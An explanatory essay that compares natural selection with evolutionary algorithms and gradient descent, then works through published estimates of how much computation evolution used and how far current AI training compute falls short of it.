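# How Biological Evolution Differs from a Compute-Limited Simulated Search for Intelligence

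## What is being compared when AI is likened to evolution?

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits that lead to more surviving offspring become more common in a population. Over roughly a billion years, it helped turn animals with a few nerve cells into human beings, and it is the only known process that has produced human intelligence unaided. People therefore often reason from it when predicting the course of artificial intelligence (AI). Some infer that engineers will be able to build a machine as capable as a person. Others use the history of life to estimate how much computation such a machine needs, or to guess how it will behave after training.

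Each of these inferences compares the history of life on Earth with a search that people run on computers. The strength of each inference depends on what the two have in common and on which computer search one means, because engineers use more than one kind.

### One beak, three searches

Natural selection resembles a search in that many variants arise and only some of them last, but no one is doing the searching. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) quotes perhaps the most commonly cited summary, Richard Lewontin's three principles from 1970: individuals in a population differ, different variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes Darwin's process as a cycle. A single round changes little,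 and it takes many to build an eye or a brain.

Finches on Daphne Major, a Galápagos island of less than 40 hectares, evolved deeper beaks and then shallower ones without anyone setting a target or scoring the birds. The medium ground finch there has a fairly short, blunt beak and eats small, soft seeds, according to *Every inch a finch*, a commentary on research into the island's birds. In 1976 and 1977 a long drought favoured plants with large, tough-shelled seeds, which only finches with unusually powerful beaks could eat. *Fluctuating selection*, a review of such cases, reports that the population's beaks deepened by about 5% in the two years to 1978, a rate of 26.1 kilodarwins. Heavy rain in 1983 brought the soft seeds back, and within a few years beak depth had roughly returned to its starting point.

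An evolutionary algorithm is a computer search that keeps a population of candidates, varies them, scores them and copies the better ones. Unlike in natural evolution, somebody has to set the target. In an invented example, the ideal beak for this season's seeds is 11 mm deep, and the program scores a beak of depth x by its error, (x − 11)², where lower is better. This scoring rule is called the fitness function. The program starts with four beaks of 8.8, 9.2, 9.6 and 10.0 mm, which average 9.4. It keeps the best two and makes two copies of each with small random changes, say 9.3, 9.9, 9.8 and 10.4. The average is now 9.85, and the program repeats the process. Two of the four changes reduced the error and two increased it, which the program could find out only by scoring them. This is called gradient-free search, because the program gets a score for each candidate but no information about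 which way to change it.

Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, calculates which way to change the beak and needs only one beak to do so. The slope of the error at depth x is 2(x − 11). At 9.4 mm the slope is −3.2, and the minus sign means that the error falls as the beak deepens. The program changes the depth by a fraction of the slope, in the opposite direction. With a fraction of one tenth, the beak goes from 9.4 to 9.72 mm, then to about 9.98, and so on towards 11. This helps only modestly when there is one number to adjust. But a neural network may have billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters), and the calculation gives a direction for every one of them at once, whereas a score is a single number however many parameters there are. Gradient descent requires an error that can be differentiated, and the survival of a finch can't be.

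These two computer methods are more similar than they look. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved that evolving a network's parameters by very small random mutations is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise added, and that the average over many independent runs is gradient descent itself. In simulations, they also saw the correspondence with mutations of ordinary size, in both shallow and deep networks. The equivalence concerns where the search goes and doesn't imply that the two methods need the same amount of computation, since averaging away the noise takes many runs.

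### What a search costs

A simulated search can need far more compute if each candidate must learn before it can be scored. A finch's genes give it a beak, but the finch may also learn during its life which seeds are worth the effort. Selection is then a slow outer loop that shapes a learner, and the bird's own learning is an inner loop. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that a fitness function for evolving AI would plausibly have to simulate brain development, learning and thought before it could score a candidate. Every trial in the outer loop would then contain a whole inner loop. If simulating one lifetime takes 10^12 operations, simulating a thousand generations of a thousand candidates takes 10^18.

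Such calculations usually count FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on a computer. People often confuse this with FLOP/s, the number of operations per second. Japan's K computer, the most powerful supercomputer when Shulman and Bostrom wrote, ran at about 10^16 FLOP/s. A year has roughly 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the machine could perform about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in a year.

A search is compute-limited when a fixed budget of operations, memory, energy and time determines how far it gets. Operations limit how many candidates the program can test and how thoroughly. Memory limits how many candidates, and how large a simulated world, the machine can hold at once. Energy use is limited by the cost of electricity. Time limits the number of generations, because the program has to score the parents before it can breed from them. A thousand computers can test a thousand candidates at once, but they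 cannot run successive generations in parallel. Evolution was also limited by matter, sunlight and time, but it did not have to convert them into arithmetic operations.

### Birds, bats and aeroplanes

The argument from evolution to AI is about as old as serious work on machine vision. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) suggested that if intelligence arose several times, it may not be so hard to construct. He pictured the common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates as something like a hydra, with a primitive nerve net, yet he cites a film of an octopus working out how to pull the cork from a bowl with a lobster inside. Crows also evolved their intelligence separately from mammals.

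Moravec also held that evolution and engineering both try many possibilities and keep the best, and that the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of parts. Twelve parts with ten options each give 10^12 combinations. Designing them as four sub-assemblies of three parts reduces the count to 4 × 10^3, plus some overall planning. Evolution went through such stages, from proteins to cells to organs, but still had neither the time nor the space to find the best designs. Moravec wrote that cases of intelligence that arose under these constraints "should give us great confidence that we can achieve the same in ..."

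Moravec chose flight as his comparison. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people achieved it, and within a few decades of the first successes aircraft had far surpassed them. He also drew the lesson that even a crude design will fly with enough power. He estimated that the computers of the day were about a million times weaker than the nervous systems they were meant to match, and thought engineers could close the gap in a decade. A revised version, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978), states the underlying premise that designing something as good as a naturally evolved thing cannot be impossibly difficult. It also replaces "in short order" with the more careful forecast that the work will take about as long as other technological achievements have.

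The second lesson met resistance at once. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note from a file area bearing the initials of AI pioneer John McCarthy, doubts that the ideas of the time would have sufficed even with a billion times the processing power. It adds that existing computers could perhaps reach human level if somebody programmed them well enough. The objection seems right as far as it goes, because the evolution of intelligence shows that intelligence is possible, but not that a particular AI design needs only more processing power.

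*Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues against treating the brain's complexity as an obstacle. It imagines a different sceptic, who says that engineers trying to achieve flight might have to proceed as evolution did, building a large population of flying machines and adjusting the blueprints after each generation of crashes. Aircraft designers did nothing like this on evolution's scale, but whether intelligence resembles flight in this respect is disputed.

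### Chalmers's two premises

The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduced the argument to two premises:

- (i) Intelligence of the human level came about through evolution.
- (ii) If evolution managed this, people can build AI before long.

It follows that there will be AI before long, unless something such as a disaster or a decision not to build it prevents it. By "AI" Chalmers means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and by "before long" he means within centuries, so his claim is much weaker than Moravec's. He supports (ii) by arguing that evolution works without intelligence or foresight, so people, who have both, should in principle be able to produce intelligence much faster.

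Chalmers notes that one can resist the argument by denying that evolution produced intelligence, or by saying that it needed supernatural help, an enormous amount of luck, or a history too complex for anyone to duplicate. He responds by inserting "mechanically and nonmiraculously" into both premises. This makes (ii) more plausible and shifts most of the doubts to (i), which anyone who believes evolution needed supernatural intervention or extraordinary luck must now reject.

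Some critics still rejected the argument. The *Introduction* to a symposium on Chalmers's paper reports that the philosopher Arkady Plotnitsky holds that nobody can simulate microphysical processes to arbitrary precision and that the evolutionary argument fails to show that AI will come soon. The point about microphysics is a problem for copying nature atom by atom, which premise (ii) does not involve. Chalmers treats artificial evolution, machine learning, direct programming and brain emulation as separate possible routes to AI, and his two premises do not specify which one.

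### Two arguments under one name

That silence about the route hides an ambiguity, and Shulman and Bostrom's paper is useful mainly because it separates the two things one might mean. Their *argument from problem difficulty* uses evolution as evidence that the problem is not too hard for anyone:

- (1′) Evolution produced human intelligence.
- (2′) If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
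- (3′) If it is non-hard for evolutionary processes, then building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
- (4′) If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

Their *argument from evolutionary algorithms* proposes to do what evolution did, on a computer. It keeps (1′) and (2′) and replaces the rest with one quantitative premise:

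- (3″) Before long we will be able to run genetic algorithms (a common kind of evolutionary algorithm) on computers fast enough to recreate, on a human timescale, all the optimisation that natural selection performed on the way to human intelligence.

"Non-hard" means roughly that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the first nervous systems to human brains, so that most planets with life would evolve human-level intelligence. This does not follow from (1′), because observers would find that intelligence had evolved on their own planet even if it rarely evolves.

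Premise (3′) requires a reason to think engineers are good at finding clever designs, and as Shulman and Bostrom observe, that reason has to come from outside the evolutionary argument. Someone optimistic enough about engineers doesn't need the evolutionary argument, since such engineers could solve even problems that were extremely hard for blind selection. The argument therefore works best on a reader who thinks engineers can probably match evolution but is unsure whether they can do anything harder. Premise (3″) at least allows a calculation, although its truth depends on savings from cleverer search that Shulman and Bostrom could not estimate.

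The differences between evolution and a computer search press on these premises unequally:

| Difference | Premise it bears on | How |
|---|---|---|
| The sheer amount of computation in evolutionary history | (3″) | A search must match it or find a way to need less |
| A physical world that tested every organism at no charge | (3″) | A simulation has to spend operations on bodies and surroundings |
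| Possible luck on Earth | (2′), and so both arguments | Success might take evolution on a vast number of planets |
| Selection for traits other than intelligence | (3″), in its favour | Engineers can leave out much of what evolution did |
| How much each trial reveals | (3″) and (3′) | Poor feedback makes evolutionary algorithms slow; gradient descent gives engineers an alternative |
| The record of evolution inside computers | (3″) | It tests whether computing power is the only thing missing |

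Luck is the only entry that weakens both arguments. Most of the others could make the plan to rerun evolution unworkable without weakening the argument from problem difficulty.

### Three conclusions that need different evidence

Neither argument covers every use of the analogy. People draw at least three conclusions from it: that human-level AI is feasible, that it needs at most a certain amount of computation, and that training will have certain results, such as sudden leaps in ability or goals the trainers did not intend.

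The claim that AI is feasible relies least on the comparison with evolution. A deep-beaked finch shows that deep beaks are possible, whatever produced them. Concluding that something possible will happen soon requires further premises, such as (3′) and (4′).

An upper limit on computation also requires a measurement. The best-known attempt is the evolution anchor, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimate that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed about 10^41 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, explain that this is a soft upper bound if human designs and training methods are assumed to be at least as efficient as natural selection. One can reject the number and still accept the feasibility claim. According to their summary of the critics, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, would discard Cotra's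 biological estimates entirely, for reasons that suggest AI will arrive much sooner.

Using evolution to predict the results of training requires the strongest assumption, that the two processes are alike in whatever respect produced the result. Suppose that finches evolved deeper beaks and also became heavier, because the same genes affect both traits. A pigeon breeder could reasonably expect something similar. But gradient descent on the single number in the example above would not change body weight, which is not in the formula. So a person can accept that evolution shows AI to be feasible, and even that it puts a limit on the compute required, without learning anything about what goals a trained system will have.

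The second conclusion can also confuse what evolution took to produce human intelligence with what people would need to simulate an evolution-like process that does the same. Ahuja and Schmidt note that critics of the anchor do not explicitly distinguish these two quantities. On Daphne Major, the first quantity was two years and several hundred birds, with no arithmetic. The second depends on how detailed the simulation is. The four-beak program imitates the change with a few dozen operations per generation, a model with every seed and jaw muscle would need enormously more, and a model of every atom on the island is infeasible.

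It is fairly clear what a simulation of the evolution of a finch's beak could leave out, but much less clear for intelligence. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about fifteen hours trying to work out the least detailed world in which natural selection might still produce intelligent life. They gave up, partly because an estimate based on such a world would rest only on speculation about what evolution could have taken, rather than on what it did take.

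## How much computation did evolution use, and could computers match it?

Estimating evolution's computation requires deciding which natural events count as operations and how many operations each is worth, because evolution did no arithmetic. Most estimates count the activity of nerve cells. Others are based on how much computation the sunlight reaching the Earth could have powered. The results span eleven orders of magnitude (factors of ten), from about 10^40 to 10^51 FLOP. The evolution anchor, at 10^41 FLOP, is near the low end.

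### Ten thousand operations a second per worm

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, multiplied the time since the first nervous systems appeared by the computation that all nervous systems perform each second. Nearly all animals have neurons, so she assumed neurons are about as old as animals. An online database of evolutionary splits puts the origin of animals about 600 million years ago, or 2 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounded to 10^16.

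The computation per second depends on what a typical animal is, and Cotra chose the nematode, a tiny worm. Estimates of the number of nematodes alive run from 10^20 to 10^22, and she took 10^21. The much-studied species *Caenorhabditis elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, the connections between neurons, and she credited each worm with 10^4 FLOP/s, a little over one operation per synapse per second. All the worms together then perform 10^25 FLOP/s, and the total is:

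10^21 worms × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

Leaving out every animal with a larger brain makes little difference to the estimate. If a human brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, as Cotra assumed, seven billion people add up to 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms. There were also far fewer people during almost all of human evolution, whereas she thought the number of tiny animals had probably stayed about the same. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander agrees that the other animals add a negligible amount, although he gives the anchor as 10^45 FLOP, ten thousand times Cotra's figure.

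Uncertainty about the number of worms could by itself move the answer to 10^40 or 10^42. The calculation also assumes that the animal population has been as large as today's since the first neurons evolved, though the seas may have held far fewer animals then. Cotra wrote that she had spent the least time on this hypothesis and that more research could easily improve her inputs.

Counting evolution's computation only from the first neuron onward is a choice. Shulman and Bostrom note that between 4 and 6 × 10^30 prokaryotes (bacteria and other simple cells) are alive today, against only about 10^19 insects, so a count of all organisms would be almost entirely microbes. They leave microbes out because engineers can run computers on electricity and don't have to reinvent the chemistry by which cells obtain energy. They also cite Eric Baum's dissenting view that some developments relevant to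 AI came earlier, in the way the genome is organised. Cotra had a related worry that, for early animals with very few neurons, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system.

### What the anchor was for

Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, using the methods of 2020. The evolution anchor, at 10^41 FLOP, was one of her six guides to the answer. She thought it about 90% likely that this much computation or less would be enough. That figure combines 80% for the five anchors that require less computation, including one based on a human lifetime and one based on the genome, with 10% for the evolution anchor itself. The evolution anchor's 10% weight is therefore not the chance that 10^41 FLOP would be enough. The last 10% covered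 the possibility that even evolution's computation would fall short, in which case she assumed no transformative AI this century. She could see someone defending 25% for that possibility, but not 50%.

Ahuja and Schmidt's phrase "soft upper bound" suits the number because Cotra expected the real requirement to be lower but allowed that it could be higher. It could be higher if training gets stuck in mediocre designs that no small change improves, or if the model has to be far larger than a human brain. She also assumed that researchers would have the data and simulated environments that such training needs.

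Her main evidence that 10^41 is generous came from existing AI systems. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. At 10^25 FLOP/s, the worms perform that much computation in a hundredth of a second. If engineers needed as much computation as evolution did, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals. Ahuja and Schmidt make the same comparison with OpenAI's GPT-4, whose training they put at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or about two seconds of worm activity. By that reasoning, GPT-4 should have been at most as capable as a nematode, yet it writes essays and computer code.

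The comparison is persuasive about particular skills, but it is weaker evidence about how much computation it takes to produce intelligence from scratch, because GPT-4 learned from text written by people, and evolution had already used a great deal of computation to produce them. Still, it would be a strange coincidence if computers could acquire language, vision and motor control with a tiny fraction of the computation evolution used, but needed as much as evolution did for everything else.

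Cotra nevertheless kept the anchor at 10^41 FLOP, although she believed that engineers could improve on evolution in fairly straightforward ways, such as keeping smaller populations. She kept it there partly to make up for things she might have missed, such as the DNA. She also estimated that training a neural network somewhat larger than the brain on tasks lasting about a year would take 10^38 FLOP. The evolution anchor assumes a search less efficient than gradient descent, so an evolution estimate below 10^38 would have been odd.

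### Insects instead of worms

Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar calculation eight years earlier with insects. They assumed 10^19 insects, each with 10^5 neurons, like a fruit fly. This errs on the high side, since most small insects may have only a few thousand. They multiplied the total of 10^24 neurons by ten to include birds, mammals, reptiles and small crustaceans, which gave 10^25. By comparison, the world's entire human population before farming had fewer than 10^18 neurons.

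They then asked how fast a computer would have to be to replay a billion years of this in a single year. Such a replay runs a billion times faster than life, so every second the computer must simulate 10^25 × 10^9 = 10^34 neuron-seconds. What that costs depends on how closely the program imitates a neuron:

- An extremely simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, so the computer needs 10^37 FLOP/s.
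- The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces the electrical behaviour of a real neuron, takes 1.2 million FLOP/s, which brings the requirement to about 10^40.
- A model that divides each neuron into many compartments takes another 1,000 to 10,000 times as much, for up to 10^44.
- A model that treats whole systems of neurons as units takes 100 to 1,000 times less than the simple one, or 1 to 10 FLOP/s per neuron. The computer then needs 10^34 to 10^35.

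The paper gives the range as 10^31 to 10^44. The upper bound is correct, but the lower bound should be 10^34 based on the paper's inputs. Subtracting the three orders of magnitude for the most abstract models twice would give 10^31, but it is only a guess that this caused the error.

The slip affects one of the paper's claims. Shulman and Bostrom observed that ordinary computers had been growing ten times more powerful about every 6.7 years, and concluded that even a century of this would not close the gap from the K computer's 10^16 FLOP/s. A century at that rate gives 15 orders of magnitude, which would take the K computer almost exactly to the printed figure of 10^31, so the claim is barely true on that figure. On the corrected figure, the computer would still be three orders of magnitude short after a century and would need about another twenty years.

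These are speeds, whereas the evolution anchor is a total. Over its full year, the replay would take between 3 × 10^41 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP. For comparison, *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so Cotra's 10^21 worms have about 3 × 10^23 neurons, at roughly 30 FLOP/s per neuron.

| | Neurons alive at once | FLOP/s per neuron | Seconds | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 3 × 10^23 | 30 | 10^16 | 10^41 |
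| Shulman and Bostrom, most abstract model | 10^25 | 1 | 3 × 10^16 | 3 × 10^41 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, simple neurons | 10^25 | 10^3 | 3 × 10^16 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, most detailed neurons | 10^25 | 10^10 | 3 × 10^16 | 3 × 10^51 |

The two estimates nearly agree at the low end, partly by luck. Shulman and Bostrom assume about thirty times as many neurons, but their lowest figure for the computation needed to simulate each neuron is about a thirtieth as large, so these differences cancel. The remaining factor of three comes from the longer duration.

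Nearly all the remaining disagreement is about how much computation it takes to simulate a neuron. Even with an exact count of every insect and worm on Earth, estimates would still span ten orders of magnitude, because nobody knows how much of what happens inside a neuron matters to thinking. The same uncertainty applies to a single human brain, for which Ahuja and Schmidt cite estimates from a report by Joe Carlsmith that range from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

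### Counting sunlight instead of neurons

An estimate that started from energy would avoid having to count animals. Ahuja and Schmidt describe one by the forecaster Ege Erdil, who treated the Earth as a computer that runs on sunlight. The planet takes in about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. A result in physics called Landauer's principle gives the least energy that any process can use to erase one bit of information:

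E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.4 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of outer space, erasing a bit costs about 3 × 10^−23 joules, and a year of sunlight would pay for about 10^47 erasures. Erdil then made four reductions:

| Reason for the reduction | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, and the cost rises with temperature | 2 |
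| One FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures | 2 to 3 |
| Real physical systems use much more energy than the minimum | 4 to 5 |
| Most of the energy plays no part in evolution | 2 to 3 |

Together they remove 10 to 13 orders of magnitude, which leaves 10^34 to 10^37 FLOP a year. Erdil used 10^36, which comes to 10^45 FLOP over a billion years.

Ahuja and Schmidt like this method because scientists know the Earth's energy budget fairly well, but the result is much less certain than the budget. The correction for temperature is plain physics, while the others are rough guesses that together span a factor of a thousand. A physical limit would include only the corrections for temperature and for erasures per FLOP, which gives 10^51 to 10^52 FLOP over a billion years. Erdil's 10^45 FLOP is an estimate of the computation that actually took place, which is below that limit.

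Ahuja and Schmidt tried to improve on the estimate based on Landauer's minimum by using the efficiency of a person instead. Much sunlight never does anything that resembles computation (about 23% goes straight back into space), so they reasoned that a human must get more FLOP from a joule than the planet does on average. Converting the Earth's energy at the human rate should then give an upper limit. The tops of their ranges are 2 × 10^40 FLOP using the energy a whole body consumes and 6 × 10^40 using the brain's energy alone. Their best guesses are about a thousand times lower, at roughly 2 × 10^37 and 9 × 10^37.

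These numbers are hard to reproduce from the method Ahuja and Schmidt describe. A brain uses about 20 watts, so at 10^15 FLOP/s it performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. A billion years of sunlight is 4 × 10^33 joules. The product is 2 × 10^47 FLOP, about three million times the published limit, so the spreadsheet behind the figures must contain further reductions or quite different inputs. Ahuja and Schmidt posted the work as a draft and warned that it might not be fully fact-checked. I would not lower the evolution anchor based on this work.

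These figures may not all measure the same thing. Cotra estimated the computation done by nervous systems. Erdil's figure covers any information processing on Earth, which might include cells copying their DNA, so it should be larger than Cotra's, and it is. Ahuja and Schmidt's figures are upper limits, so they should also be larger than Cotra's, but they are two to five times smaller. At least one of the calculations must therefore have a wrong input. A factor of five is a small discrepancy, though, given that the number of worms is uncertain by a factor of a hundred.

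Shulman and Bostrom instead estimated the computation needed to imitate neurons on a computer. The Earth's energy budget doesn't limit this estimate because, as Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge, simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself. At the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range, the replay would need 3 × 10^51 FLOP, about as much as perfectly efficient computers could have performed with all the sunlight the Earth has taken in over a billion years. This suggests that rerunning evolution is infeasible if every neuron must be simulated in such detail, not that they miscalculated.

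### From Grok 4 to 10^41

In September 2026, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the resources going into AI, still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) reports that Epoch AI already listed it as the largest a year earlier. Growth has probably not stopped, since companies often keep their figures secret and Epoch AI has to infer the computation for some models from benchmark scores. Epoch AI also counts only the final run as "training compute", so its figures leave out experiments.

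The evolution anchor is 2 × 10^14 times the computation used to train Grok 4, or 14.3 orders of magnitude more. Training Grok 4 took as much computation as the worms in Cotra's estimate perform in 50 seconds. If some undisclosed run has used ten times as much as Grok 4, the gap is still 13.3 orders of magnitude.

According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. A fivefold increase is 0.7 orders of magnitude, so the gap would close in 14.3 / 0.7, or about 20 years, and the interval makes that 18 to 24. The same sum for the other estimates gives:

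| Estimate | Total FLOP | Gap in orders of magnitude | Years at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt, energy of the body | 2 × 10^40 | 13.6 | 19 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, energy of the brain | 6 × 10^40 | 14.1 | 20 |
| Cotra | 10^41 | 14.3 | 20 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, most abstract model | 3 × 10^41 | 14.8 | 21 |
| Erdil | 10^45 | 18.3 | 26 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, most detailed neurons | 3 × 10^51 | 24.8 | 35 |

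It is doubtful that fivefold yearly growth would last the sixteen years needed to cover eleven orders of magnitude, though if it did, it would hardly matter who is right. Growth has been far faster than the improvement in chips that Shulman and Bostrom extrapolated because companies have also been spending more money and training for longer. Neither can keep increasing at the same rate for decades. Longer training has supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI expects that the end of this trend could slow growth after 2027. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* already uses a lower growth rate of 3.6-fold a year, which would stretch the 20 years to 26.

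Alexander also reports that better algorithms make each operation about three times more useful every year. Counting both effects, growth is 10.7-fold a year, and the gap would close in 14 years. However, the algorithmic progress consists of better ways to train neural networks. It would help someone build a transformative model, but it would not necessarily reduce the computation needed to simulate 10^21 worms.

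Energy is a harder obstacle to overcome than money. Epoch AI describes a data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips and a capacity of 1.1 gigawatts. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at the precision common in training, so the site performs roughly 6 × 10^11 FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, 10^41 FLOP would take 1.6 × 10^29 joules, as much as the Earth absorbs from the Sun in 40,000 years. This assumes the chips always run at full speed, which they never do in practice.

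Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to do over 225 GPT-4-size training runs a month by the end of 2027. That is about 5 × 10^27 FLOP a month. At that rate, 10^41 FLOP would take nearly two trillion years.

Chips will improve, but Landauer's principle also limits how efficient they can become. If each FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, as Erdil assumed, then a perfect conventional computer at room temperature would still need 3 × 10^22 to 3 × 10^23 joules for 10^41 FLOP. Humanity uses about 6 × 10^20 joules a year for all purposes, so this is 50 to 500 years of its current energy use. Reversible computers, which don't erase information, could in principle avoid this limit, but nobody has built one that works at anything like this scale.

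In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky argues that Cotra's framework is useful for estimating when it would be surprising not to have transformative AI yet, rather than for naming a likely year. He puts the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about two in three, partly because of a projection from her model that people will by then be able to afford as many computations as all the animals in history performed. Taken literally, that projection requires reversible computing or a vastly larger energy supply. His other reasons, such as eighty years to find better algorithms, don't depend on it.

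For the same reason, faster computers alone cannot support premise (3″) of the argument from evolutionary algorithms. A site like Fairwater, running for a year, would perform about 6 × 10^28 FLOP. To recreate human intelligence with that much computation, an evolutionary search would have to use about a trillionth of the operations that Cotra attributes to nervous systems, even before simulating the animals' environment.

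## What did evolution get from the physical world that a simulation must pay for?

A worm's neurons fire in response to what it touches or smells, and natural selection acts on whether the worm eats, breeds and avoids predators. The soil, food and predators already existed on Earth, but a simulation has to compute them. The evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP does not include this computation.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere, in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, illustrates the omission with AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. A computer running AlphaGo has to keep track of the board as well as the program's neural network, because what the network does next depends on the position. Similarly, working out how an animal's neurons fire requires first working out what the animal senses. Sempere cares whether 10^41 is the right amount of computation because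 he finds the anchor persuasive. He accepts that anyone who used as much computation as evolution did would have a good chance of producing something as intelligent as a human.

Jennifer Lin raised a similar objection in *A review of the Bio Anchors report*, written in April 2022. In Ahuja and Schmidt's summary, she holds that a rerun of evolution needs a complex environment resembling the Earth's, a range of possible brain designs as wide as the one evolution explored, and a way to connect the brains to the environment, which means simulating at least the relevant parts of bodies, such as sense organs and muscles. Given the state of virtual reality, Lin doesn't expect the environment to be a technological bottleneck, but she thinks running it could take up a significant fraction of the total cost. She doesn't say how much.

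Cotra had considered the problem and assumed that running the model would take much more computation than running its environment. This is clearly true for a model that only reads text or looks at images. For programs that play video games, she understood that the player and the game used roughly similar amounts of computation, and she saw no reason for the game's share to grow faster than the player's. Her assumption is a reasonable guess for large neural networks, but it is much less convincing for a nematode, whose nervous system she estimates at only 10^4 FLOP/s.

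### From one games computer to every atom

Sempere's smallest world is Minecraft, a video game in which players dig and build in a landscape of blocks. He adds up the speeds of the recommended processor and graphics card and gets about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. Ahuja and Schmidt multiply this by Cotra's figure of 10^16 seconds for the whole of evolutionary history and get 5 × 10^27 FLOP. This is about ten times the computation used to train Grok 4, but 10^41 FLOP is about 20 trillion times larger.

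Their second estimate uses a model of the Earth's atmosphere that ran on the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer. Running that machine at its peak speed of 4.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s for 10^16 seconds would take about 4 × 10^29 FLOP. This is too high even on their own inputs, because the machine simulates weather faster than real time. It simulates one day of atmosphere in about 25 minutes using 4 × 10^16 FLOP, or 4.6 × 10^11 FLOP per simulated second. Simulating 10^16 seconds would therefore take 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the same as the Minecraft estimate. Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge that nobody would need to run the hardware for a billion years, but they don't correct the figure.

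Sempere also mentions a newer supercomputer for weather and climate, which cost £1.2 billion and runs at 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Running it for 10^16 seconds would take 6 × 10^32 FLOP, less than a hundred-millionth of the anchor. So simulating one atmosphere, even a very good one, would add very little to the compute needed for the worms. But a model of the atmosphere doesn't include soil, food or predators.

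At the other extreme, the blogger Meandering Moose proposes simulating everything down to the molecules, in *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*. The post argues that the brain improves during a person's life, so it makes sense to count the brain's computation and ignore the heart's. But evolution improves DNA, and a neuron matters to that process only through its effect on the animal's survival and reproduction, as do the heart, the gut and the weather. Counting only neurons therefore needs a justification, which Cotra's calculation doesn't include.

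The calculation itself is crude. It allows one operation per atom per second, and counts the atoms by starting from people and multiplying by a million to cover other life and the environment:

10^28 atoms per person × 10^10 people × 10^6 × 10^16 seconds = 10^60 FLOP

The post prints 10^70, which Ahuja and Schmidt take to be a typing error for 10^60. They also call the factor of a million arbitrary, and they doubt that every atom in every human mattered to the evolution of intelligence, which could make 10^60 too high. Their more serious objection is that the estimate is too low, because an atom's behaviour depends on the atoms around it and one operation per second is far too few to simulate that. Programs that simulate molecules typically advance in steps of around 10^−15 seconds, so even one operation per atom per step would bring the total to 10^75.

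It hardly matters which of these is closer to the truth, because even 10^60 operations is at least eight orders of magnitude more than perfectly efficient conventional computers could perform with a billion years of the Earth's sunlight. Meandering Moose accepts that nobody could build AI this way and doesn't expect anyone to need to. The post concludes that people should be less certain about when transformative AI will arrive, particularly if current designs turn out not to be enough.

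### How many worms can share a computer?

The useful range lies between one computer for the whole planet and one operation for every atom. Where a simulation falls in that range depends on how much world each animal needs, compared with how much brain it has. If an animal's brain takes b FLOP/s and its surroundings take w, then

total cost = cost of the brains × (1 + w/b)

If every animal gets its own Minecraft-grade world, the compute per world, w, is 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. A nematode's brain needs only b = 10^4 FLOP/s, so its world takes fifty million times as much compute as its brain, and the total rises from 10^41 to 5 × 10^48 FLOP. For a human brain at 10^15 FLOP/s, the same world adds only 0.05% to the compute needed for the brain. The world and the brain need equal compute when the brain runs at 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, which corresponds to about 500 million neurons at 1,000 FLOP/s each.

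Cotra's and Sempere's positions are therefore both correct, but for different animals. Simulating an animal's surroundings takes little compute relative to simulating its brain if the brain is large, but a lot if the brain is tiny. Worms, whose brains are tiny, account for nearly all of the anchor's 10^41 FLOP, so an estimate of the compute needed for the environment has to include their surroundings, not only those of humans.

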